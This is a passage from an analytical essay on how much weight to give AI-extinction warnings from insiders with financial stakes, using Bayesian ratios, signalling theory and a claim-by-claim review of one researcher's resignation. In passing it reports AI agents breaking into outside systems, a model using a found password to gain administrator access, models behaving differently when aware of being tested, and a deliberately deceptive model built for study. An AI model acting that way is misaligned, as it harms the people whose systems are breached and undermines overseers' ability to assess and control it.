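A warning from the speaker who gains by warning is still some evidence, because it is twice as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. This speaker's silence is evidence of lower risk, since it is a third as likely if the risk is high (20%) as if it is low (60%). Silence from the speaker who loses by warning should hardly reassure anyone, because it is 0.71 times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low.

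The same arithmetic applies to people who say that the risk is low.

| Speaker | Reassures if the risk is high | Reassures if it is low | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 10% | 60% | 1/6 | 1.8% |
| Gains by reassuring | 40% | 80% | 1/2 | 5.3% |
| Loses by reassuring | 2% | 30% | 1/15 | 0.7% |

Often a listener doesn't know what a speaker stands to gain. If the speaker is equally likely to have no stake or to gain by warning, the listener should average the two types' probabilities of warning before dividing. The average is 70% if the risk is high and 25% if it is low, so the ratio is 2.8.

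### Cheap talk, costly signals and admissions

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such talk can convey. In their best-known example, the size of a danger can be anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows the value. The listener wants a reaction that matches the danger, but the speaker wants a slightly stronger one, say by 0.1.

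If the listener believed exact numbers, the speaker would inflate them, so a listener who understood this would not believe them. The speaker can credibly say only whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). If the speaker wants a reaction stronger by 0.25 or more, no message is credible. A listener might therefore reasonably believe an insider with a stake in the outcome who says the risk is serious, but learn little from whether that insider puts it at 10% or 25%.

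A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would lose too much by doing it. The idea comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which explains how a degree could help an employer pick out able workers even if students learned nothing useful. The degree works as a signal if studying is easier for able people, so that getting one is worth the effort only for them.

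A resignation is stronger evidence that a warning is sincere when the researcher gives up more relative to what they gain. Suppose a researcher who resigns with a warning gives up shares worth $2 million and gains fame worth $1 million. Someone who didn't believe the warning would stay, because leaving would lose them $1 million overall. Someone who did believe it might leave anyway, because they would give up more than $1 million to stop building something they think could kill everyone. But if the fame were worth $3 million, the person who didn't believe the warning would resign too, so resigning would no longer be evidence of sincerity.

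American courts use a similar idea. They normally exclude hearsay, a report of what somebody said outside court, but Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest. The speaker must be unavailable to testify, and the statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to remarks that are themselves damaging, because a person who confesses to one thing may still lie about everything around it.

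The rule only concerns sincerity, so a forecast from someone who made even a large sacrifice is no better evidence than the same forecast from an insider already known to be honest.

### Salaries, shares and careers

For most ties to AI it isn't obvious whether they favour alarm or reassurance.

| Tie | How it could favour reassurance | How it could favour alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | An employee who frightens customers may lose the job | A company that values worriers may promote them |
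| Unvested shares (promised, but lost on leaving) | A protest resignation means giving them up | They are worth more if alarm makes the product look powerful |
| Vested shares (already earned) | They are worth less if alarm leads to strict rules | Same as for unvested shares |
| Outside funding | Donors who own shares in a lab may prefer gentle critics | Donors who fear AI pay people who share the fear |
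| Reputation | A known optimist would lose face by changing sides | So would a known pessimist |
| Future career | Labs and investors hire people who want to build | Advocacy groups hire people who warn |

Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned in September 2026, and employees had to stay for six before any shares vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. Most Google researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

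That is true of Anthropic, and it makes pretence less likely. He could have waited two months, collected the shares and given the same warning. But outsiders don't know how much the shares would have been worth, and his warning made him famous, so Spence's comparison is hard to complete. He may not have expected the fame. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* also reports that he told a Stanford event in November that he wasn't sure leaving had been right and might go back to the industry.

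Coxon also still held shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He stood to lose money if warnings lead to strict rules, but to gain if they make the technology look powerful, as the marketing hypothesis holds. He accused both companies, so he wasn't just attacking a rival of the one whose shares he owned.

The Stanford political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon whether the shares undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money. A few days later, after people had mocked him online, he pledged to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The gift could be a much larger sacrifice than the unvested shares, but because it followed the mockery, it is weaker evidence of what he believed in September. He hadn't named the recipients and planned to work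 for a non-profit himself, so the sacrifice would be clearest if none of them went on to employ him.

Keeping the shares until then wasn't good evidence of insincerity either. Many people who believe an industry does harm keep money they earned in it, and OpenAI wouldn't have slowed down if Coxon had sold the shares earlier.

He told Axios that he feared Anthropic would compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he had not seen it do so. The second statement is more credible because he is a critic, and someone trying to make the company look bad would have had good reason to leave it out.

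In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), a columnist credits Coxon for giving up his shares, since nobody can accuse him of preaching while waiting to profit from Anthropic's stock market listing. She also complains that he offered no emails, screenshots or specific incidents. Both points can be right, because giving up the shares is evidence only of his sincerity.

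### Research on sponsors and disclosure

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. For example, if 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, a factor of 1.27 would mean that 76% of sponsored studies did.

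The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so a reader who relied on those checks would have missed the difference. Companies may compare their drug with a weak rival or leave disappointing trials unpublished. They may also choose to test drugs they have good reason to think will work, in which case part of the gap isn't bias.

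A lab that tests its own model similarly decides which tests to run, when to stop and what to publish, so its favourable reports should count for less even if every test was competent. The factors of 1.27 and 1.34 don't apply to labs, however. They compare how often two groups of studies were favourable, whether or not the products worked, so they aren't likelihood ratios. A manufacturer also nearly always wants its drug to look good, whereas a lab might gain or lose from an alarming result. And there are no independent trials to compare with an insider's forecast of human extinction.

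Telling listeners about a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close suggested a figure. The researchers always paid the guessers more for accuracy, but varied how they paid the advisers and whether the guessers knew how the advisers were paid.

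| What the adviser earned more for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. The guessers knew to discount the advice but didn't discount it enough, and they earned less with disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the expected discount and felt freer to mislead people whom the experimenters had warned.

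A researcher who says "I own shares in my company" gives listeners useful information, but they shouldn't be less sceptical because of it. The experiment is a limited guide to AI because the advisers were students playing for small sums, they knew exactly which answer paid, and a bad estimate wouldn't hurt their reputations later. Disclosure can also work better when people can drop the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often chose to avoid them. Coxon's pledge, which came after questions about his shares, is consistent with that finding.

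### The marketing hypothesis

The marketing hypothesis is the view that labs and their staff warn of catastrophe because it makes their product look powerful or invites rules that favour them. The most plausible version doesn't require anyone to lie. A company can hire people who sincerely fear AI and publicise their fears most when it helps the business. Customers may infer that a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe could also do their routine work. Rules that require audits and lawyers take a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a small rival's. Debate about extinction also draws attention away from harms that a company could be sued over today.

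In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state laws that was damaging startups.

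Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei published a rebuttal a week after the charge, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also took Anthropic's side (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply makes it hard to believe that Anthropic backed the law to crush startups, but the company may still have wanted a law it could easily comply with.

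Most of the public seems to disagree with Sacks about motives. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that in a Politico poll in six Western countries, more people thought lab employees really believed AI could kill everyone than thought their warnings were marketing. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing. But respondents had no special access to what employees think, so their answers are better evidence of public trust than of employees' sincerity.

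The marketing hypothesis implies things that people can check, but selling products and winning favourable rules would leave different traces.

| | If warnings help to sell products | If warnings help to win rules | If warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | They cluster around launches and share sales | They cluster around bills | They began before there was anything to sell, and follow new evidence of danger |
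| Private speech | Milder than public speech | Strong in front of officials | As strong as public speech, or stronger |
| Costly rules | The company opposes them | It backs those that hurt rivals more | It backs some that hurt the company itself |

#### Timing

The timing of recent warnings is weak evidence of whether they were advertising. Anthropic submitted its draft share filing on 1 June 2026, Coxon and Evan Hubinger spoke out in September, and the company sold its shares in November. That sequence fits advertising, but it also fits sincere concern. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which would have made sincere people more alarmed regardless of the stock market.

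Older statements are more useful because the people who made them had less money at stake in AI. Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hubinger co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), about how a trained system could come to hide its aims, two years before Anthropic was founded. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), so it was below $400 million in 2024.

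People who warned about AI before the labs had products can't have invented their fears to sell them. But a company without revenue still needs money and staff, and people who took the danger seriously attracted some of the early donors, investors and engineers in AI. The early statements rule out the idea that the labs made up the danger once they had customers, but not the idea that labs talk about it more when it pays.

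Reports from inside Anthropic in 2023 are weaker evidence than they look, because the company had let the journalists in and they wrote in July, the month it released Claude 2. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a meeting where Hubinger planned a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. Kevin Roose, whom Willison quotes, found that dread was a "dominant theme" of his conversations at the company. Hubinger's experiment is better evidence than the dread Roose reported, because it took up researchers' time and could have shown that Hubinger's worry was mistaken. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, warned him in the meeting not to assume that the deception would survive.

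#### Private speech

If the warnings were only for show, people should sound calmer in private. Coxon claimed the opposite in his resignation thread, which Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translates. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in public to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He gave no names, so others would have to confirm this. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also say in Palisade's videos that their fears are sincere and not marketing. That assurance is weak evidence, because employees would say the same thing if they were marketing.

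Lawsuits can reveal messages that their writers didn't expect the public to read. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI produced an email from May 2015 in which Altman told Musk he had been thinking a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it almost certainly wasn't. This supports the view that Altman's fears were real, but less strongly than a private diary would, because Musk was already worried about AI and Altman went on to ask him to support a new lab.

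The critic Mikhail Samin makes the contrary claim about Anthropic. He says Clark talks about alignment in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when he meets government officials. If he is right, that counts against Sacks's version of the hypothesis, since a company that used fear to win rules would use it on the people who make them. It fits better with the idea that Anthropic uses warnings to attract staff. A sincere lobbyist might also say less about extinction if officials stopped listening whenever it came up. Samin urges readers to ask the officials, whose accounts would be better evidence than his or Clark's.

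#### Costly rules

Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in July 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. After legislators amended SB 1047, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. According to a critic's post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic also argued against mandatory safety plans, an independent agency and enforcement before any harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight.

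Critics of Anthropic's lobbying make incompatible accusations. Sacks thinks the company frightens people to get regulation, and Samin thinks it resists regulation while talking about danger. Its opposition to SB 1047 is evidence for Samin's view and against Sacks's. A sincere company could also have opposed the bill because it thought the bill was badly designed, but that explanation becomes less probable the more often a company objects to rules that would cost it a lot.

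Voluntary promises should also help to distinguish the explanations, because keeping them can hurt the company. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it was supposed to hold back models until it had adequate safeguards. The original policy already allowed the company to revise its commitments if rivals didn't match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The blog notes that Anthropic's valuation was higher at every step, but it was rising nearly all the time, so any series of changes would have fitted that pattern.

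A company might make weaker promises because its fears were only branding, or because sincere people there think they must keep up with less careful rivals. Weaker promises are therefore better evidence about how far to trust a lab's promises than about what its staff believe. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the labs exaggerate how much they depend on one another. He told Reuters, in the story that The Jerusalem Post carried, that someone doing a very dangerous thing should "just slow down". A lab that calls for everyone to slow down together gives up little until others agree.

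Some of the developers' actions did cost them money. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That goes beyond slogans, but it is a small share for a danger that the company's chief executive puts at 10–25%. OpenAI confidentially filed for its own listing in June but then put it off, and Altman cited safety. The delay may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because the company could still raise money privately and had reportedly done so by November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

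Taken together, the evidence makes it very unlikely that the fear is faked, but it is still quite plausible that companies publicise it selectively. If a company would issue a warning as marketing whatever the risk, that warning is not evidence of either danger or safety.

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

A company has more at stake when it warns of risks in a prospectus, the document it gives investors before selling them shares, than in an interview. The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk, because doing so set it apart from competitors. Now its officers and directors had to sign a statement of the risks, and investors could sue if it was misleading.

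Anthropic published its S-1 filing on 26 October 2026. The filing states that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI (Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

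The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing proves little. Companies commonly list a wide range of risks, says Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Each risk a company lists helps protect it from lawsuits, so lawyers tend to include remote ones. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows that Anthropic's section has 69,800 words, while the one from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400.

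The sentence about humanity is more unusual. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. The law alone can't explain the sentence, because SpaceX, which also has an AI lab, had listed under the same law in June. But Anthropic's executives had talked publicly about catastrophe for years, so omitting the sentence would have been legally riskier for Anthropic than for a company that had said less. The sentence therefore mostly repeats earlier warnings under stricter conditions, and it should add little weight for a listener who has already counted those warnings.

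Anthropic also risked little by writing that AI "could" pose such risks, because no course of events would make that false. The document gives no probability for human extinction. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and treated controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic gave investors a milder warning than its staff had given the public. That would count against the theory that warnings of extinction raise the share price, because a company that believed the theory would have emphasized those warnings more when selling shares.

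Other passages are closer to a statement against interest. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access and view someone's personal information. It also admitted that models' awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". These disclosures about its own products could put customers off, and false ones could bring lawsuits. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. That claim helps the company, and under the Supreme Court's distinction in *Williamson*, it doesn't become more credible by appearing beside an admission. The same is true of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for developing AI for humanity's benefit. L.A. Times' *Anthropic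 says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term.

Anthropic also told investors that its positions on safety could cost it money. The possible consequences it listed included investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). President Trump had already told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models, but he did so after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance at home or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was therefore penalized for restricting its product, not for predicting extinction. The direct loss was also small, because Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts brought in less than 1% of revenue. The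 Commerce Department's export restrictions in June did more damage, because Anthropic had to switch off two models for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions.

The share sale in November was the largest ever, at about $81 billion, according to The Standard. The purchases don't show that the buyers thought the warning was false. Someone who expects a 10% chance of human extinction would lose everything in that event whether they held shares, bonds or cash, so that risk gives them no reason to avoid the shares. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and its bonds.

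The sale also gives little support to the hypothesis that warnings about AI are marketing. Anthropic had sought a valuation of $2 trillion in September but sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, after two months in which the warnings had reached more people than ever. The warnings may have lowered the price, or slower revenue growth may have, but neither explanation suggests that the warnings helped the business.

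### The interests of critics and charities

People who call the warnings exaggerated often have a financial interest too. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, played down the dangers in September 2026 and opposed new rules, as did Sacks, according to Dima. Labs would buy fewer Nvidia chips if governments slowed AI down, and a venture capitalist like Sacks can lose money when regulation burdens startups. Their reassurances should get a ratio nearer to 1/2 than to 1/6, like those of the speaker who gains by reassuring.

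Barnett and colleagues published their attack on Yudkowsky and Soares on the website of Mechanize, the company they founded to help automate work with AI. They begin by noting that their critics say the company's work will destroy the world. If governments came to agree, Mechanize might have no business left. Readers can still check most of the essay for themselves, including the quotations from the book and the comparison between training and evolution. The financial interest matters for what readers have to take on trust, mainly whether Barnett and colleagues looked as hard for evidence against their view as for evidence in its favour.

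Mechanize also sponsored a post by Richard Hanania on what outsiders should make of extinction estimates. Hanania concludes from the wide spread of answers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey that the field can't agree on anything. He then advertises jobs at Mechanize with salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 and asks applicants to name him so that he gets credit. He discloses the sponsorship clearly, and nothing suggests that Mechanize chose his conclusion. The experiment with the coins suggests that readers may still discount the post too little. They can avoid this problem by checking the survey itself, since its figures don't depend on who sponsored the post.

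A charity that exists to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe would lose donors if people stopped believing in that risk, so its warnings need the same discount as a company's reassurances. Some of its donors may also own part of a lab, which could give it a reason to favor that lab. Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed in a post that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock and funds METR along with many groups that spread alarm. He concludes that METR is effectively on Anthropic's payroll and can't judge the company's models independently.

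Nobody has confirmed Bass's figures, and his conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were correct. A shared donor could give METR a reason to go easy on Anthropic, which would make its criticism of Anthropic more credible and its praise less so. Bass has to assume that alarm benefits Anthropic to explain why the same money would also fund alarming claims. That assumption is the marketing hypothesis, so his argument can't independently support it.

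The dependence on lab shares is real, though. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has projected future funding on the assumption that both Anthropic and OpenAI complete their listings, according to The Next Web. In November 2025 it awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, later helped investigate OpenAI's agents. A damaging report about OpenAI might help Anthropic, but it might reduce the proceeds of an OpenAI listing, so the money gave Greenblatt no clear reason to favour either conclusion.

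Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which produced much of the best-known evidence on what experts think about extinction. It was a major funder of Epoch AI, the research group where Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu worked before they started Mechanize, so its grants evidently did not make everyone who benefited from them a pessimist. A stronger test of the funding's influence would compare how evaluators with and without it grade the same models, including Anthropic's, when neither group knows which company built them.

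## Testing one warning claim by claim

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached more people than any earlier warning from a lab employee. His statement and the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, contain at least five claims. Some have strong support, but others rest on little more than the speaker's judgement.

### The thread and the reply

Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. According to the text in Mathrubhumi, he also warned that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and gain real power and resources. He wrote that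 the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes both men and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. Marks wrote that senior employees tend to be the most worried.

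Five days later Coxon told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that failing to slow down soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Report of beliefs | An anonymous survey of lab staff in which hardly anyone agreed |
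| OpenAI and Anthropic are not acting responsibly | Partly fact, partly value judgement | Records showing adequate safeguards, and a good case for building the systems at all |
| Superhuman, self-improving AI is close | Forecast | An agreed deadline passing without it |
| The risk of extinction within ten years is above 10% | Probability | Nothing outright |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Admission about an employer | A credible plan that existed before the admission |

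### What people at the labs believe

Coxon didn't say whether all the people building AI share the fear or only some. Hubinger's reply was enough to show that some do, but the BBC soon found others who don't. It asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings, and some answered "Lol" or "Haaaaaa", according to an Albanian summary of its report, Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his fear was exaggerated, because he gave so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

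These answers show that the fear isn't universal, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is. Fraser's claim was about what AI will do, and it could be true even if most of his colleagues disagreed. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a safety research company, said people were joking partly because they had heard the idea for years, but people can also joke about something that frightens them.

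Private messages are better evidence of what employees believe. The New York Times saw messages from an Anthropic company chat and quoted them in a report that also ran in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. One employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and another said Coxon had taken "the group chat public". These messages seem unlikely to be marketing, since they were written to colleagues. They also partly support Coxon's claim that insiders express more fear in private, but he was talking about executives and senior researchers, and the report doesn't give the employees' rank. It's also unclear which of Coxon's statements the first employee meant.

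Other employees agreed in public. Zeteo listed nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had issued warnings within about three days. Six of them still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One of the six, Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind, wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to "slow down", but someone worried only about smaller dangers could say the same.

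Coxon's thread prompted many of these statements, so they are not independent evidence about the danger. They are much closer to independent evidence about what the speakers believe, because each person is reporting their own view. Six employees who say they are afraid still count as six frightened employees, even if none of them would have spoken without Coxon.

A reader should now be nearly certain that a substantial number of capable people at the labs sincerely think AI could kill everyone. It is still unclear whether most people there do. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that many lab employees genuinely share Coxon's views, but that he wasn't sure they were a majority. Coxon spent three years inside two labs, but a worried person probably hears more worry than usual from friends, so that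 experience doesn't settle the question. Coxon's claim runs only to the end of the decade, which was about four years away, while Hubinger's agreement covers a longer period.

### Whether the companies are acting responsibly

The day after accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly, Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This seemed to contradict his accusation, but he was worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

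The statements are compatible because Coxon's main objection was to the race itself, which he called a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that he didn't call the safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure the companies were under. A company can follow all its own safety rules and still be irresponsible if its project is too dangerous for those rules.

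Coxon's position at Anthropic provides very little evidence about whether the company has broken its rules. He was there for only four months, and pretraining researchers may not see the safety tests. Suppose a researcher in his place would have a 20% chance of noticing corner-cutting if it was happening, and would never suspect it if it wasn't. If he noticed nothing, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the company cuts corners would be 0.8, which is only slightly reassuring. The journalist Ian Krietzberg, whom Forlini quotes, complained that Coxon revealed no non-public information about either company, so readers have no new evidence against them either.

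Coxon had been at OpenAI for longer and wrote that many people there "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Daily contact with colleagues is a reasonable basis for that opinion, but outsiders can't do much to check it.

Public records are more useful. Lambert thinks the talk of extinction is harmful, but he concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that the labs weren't watching their models closely enough. He noted that the misbehaviour had developed over months and that OpenAI had gone weeks without knowing about some of the hacks. His criticism supports Coxon's charge whether or not Coxon's fears are justified.

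According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Anthropic had also disclosed that it hadn't given its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to safety testers outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic would be careless if it skipped these tests to save time, but not at fault if a legal restriction kept it from sharing the model.

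The companies' record in the summer was mixed. Both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, according to Nolan. Yet on the day of Coxon's thread, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training on 28 August a model significantly more powerful than Astra. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, promised that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on systems it couldn't properly safeguard. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month is some evidence that the promise was sincere.

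The value judgement depends on what would happen if a company withdrew. Coxon says people at Anthropic believe they have to build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race. If it would be 12% without Anthropic, its staff have a serious defence. If it would be only 8%, because Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, the staff are increasing the risk even though they believe they are helping. Nobody has measured the effect of Anthropic's presence, and Coxon's resignation doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the risk.

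His word alone should therefore hardly change a reader's opinion of either company's conduct. The slow detection of the July attack is stronger evidence, and anyone could have learned about it without him.

### How close self-improving AI is

Coxon's warning about superhuman systems gives no date except "soon", which is too vague to score. He was more specific in a BBC interview. Super Biznes' *Twórcy sztucznej inteligencji boją się własnego dzieła*, a Polish account of the interview, reports that he described a huge number of cooperating bots taking control of much of the internet. He thought this might be as little as six months to a year away, while others in the industry had told him about two years.

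That forecast would be the easiest of Coxon's claims to test if he gave it a probability and someone defined "much of the internet". Its deadline is September 2027. Suppose he meant a 50% chance by then and a sceptic says 2%. The odds on Coxon's view relative to the sceptic's should rise 25-fold if it happens and fall by about half if it doesn't. But a failed forecast about bots would not refute the wider claim that AI will soon improve itself.

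That wider claim is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. SiliconANGLE reported that by September no lab had announced a working version, though labs were already automating parts of the work. In April, Anthropic said that Claude had completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input.

Lambert accepts that AI speeds up research but expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". Models are superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics and software engineering, and much weaker where intuition or creativity matters. People also remain a bottleneck, because they have to build the models and decide how an organisation uses its resources. He thinks automated research mainly puts more computing power into finding a good recipe for a model, and that the returns will be far lower than insiders expect. In September he had not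 seen efficiency gains compound to make models drastically smaller and cheaper, as they should in a runaway process.

A simple model shows what would settle this. Suppose the first round of AI-assisted research brings 10 units of progress, and each later round brings *r* times as much as the one before. Total progress after *n* rounds is

10 × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.8, the total never exceeds 50, however many rounds there are. If *r* is 1.1, the total reaches 159 after ten rounds and keeps growing faster. After two rounds, though, the totals are 18 and 21, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore compatible with both views. Deciding between them would require measuring whether the gains grow from round to round with computing power held fixed.

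The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman makes a related objection in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on, and another system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrites its own coding software. Klainerman compares these achievements to chemists' attempts to create life. Chemists can make many of a cell's components but can't yet make them sustain one another. The comparison is a good reason not to treat automating parts of AI development as proof that AI can sustain its own improvement. It is a weaker reason to think such AI is far off, because engineers can redesign software much faster than chemists can experiment with cells.

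One of Lambert's readers replied that the danger may not require self-improvement, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment without it. Losing control of some agents for a while doesn't require self-improvement, but losing control permanently would take a much stronger system, and Coxon's argument relies on self-improvement to produce one.

Coxon's job should add more weight to this claim than to his others about the technology, because people who do pretraining at two leading labs can see much better than the public how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Lambert grants that insiders have repeatedly forecast AI's abilities better than he did. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, also worried about the pace. A few hours before Coxon's thread, he wrote that he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast" and said he wasn't sure, according to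 Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for the claim that AI's abilities will keep growing very quickly over the next few years. The ratio should be closer to 1 for the claim that *r* is above 1, because Coxon published no relevant figures.

### What "more than 10%" rests on

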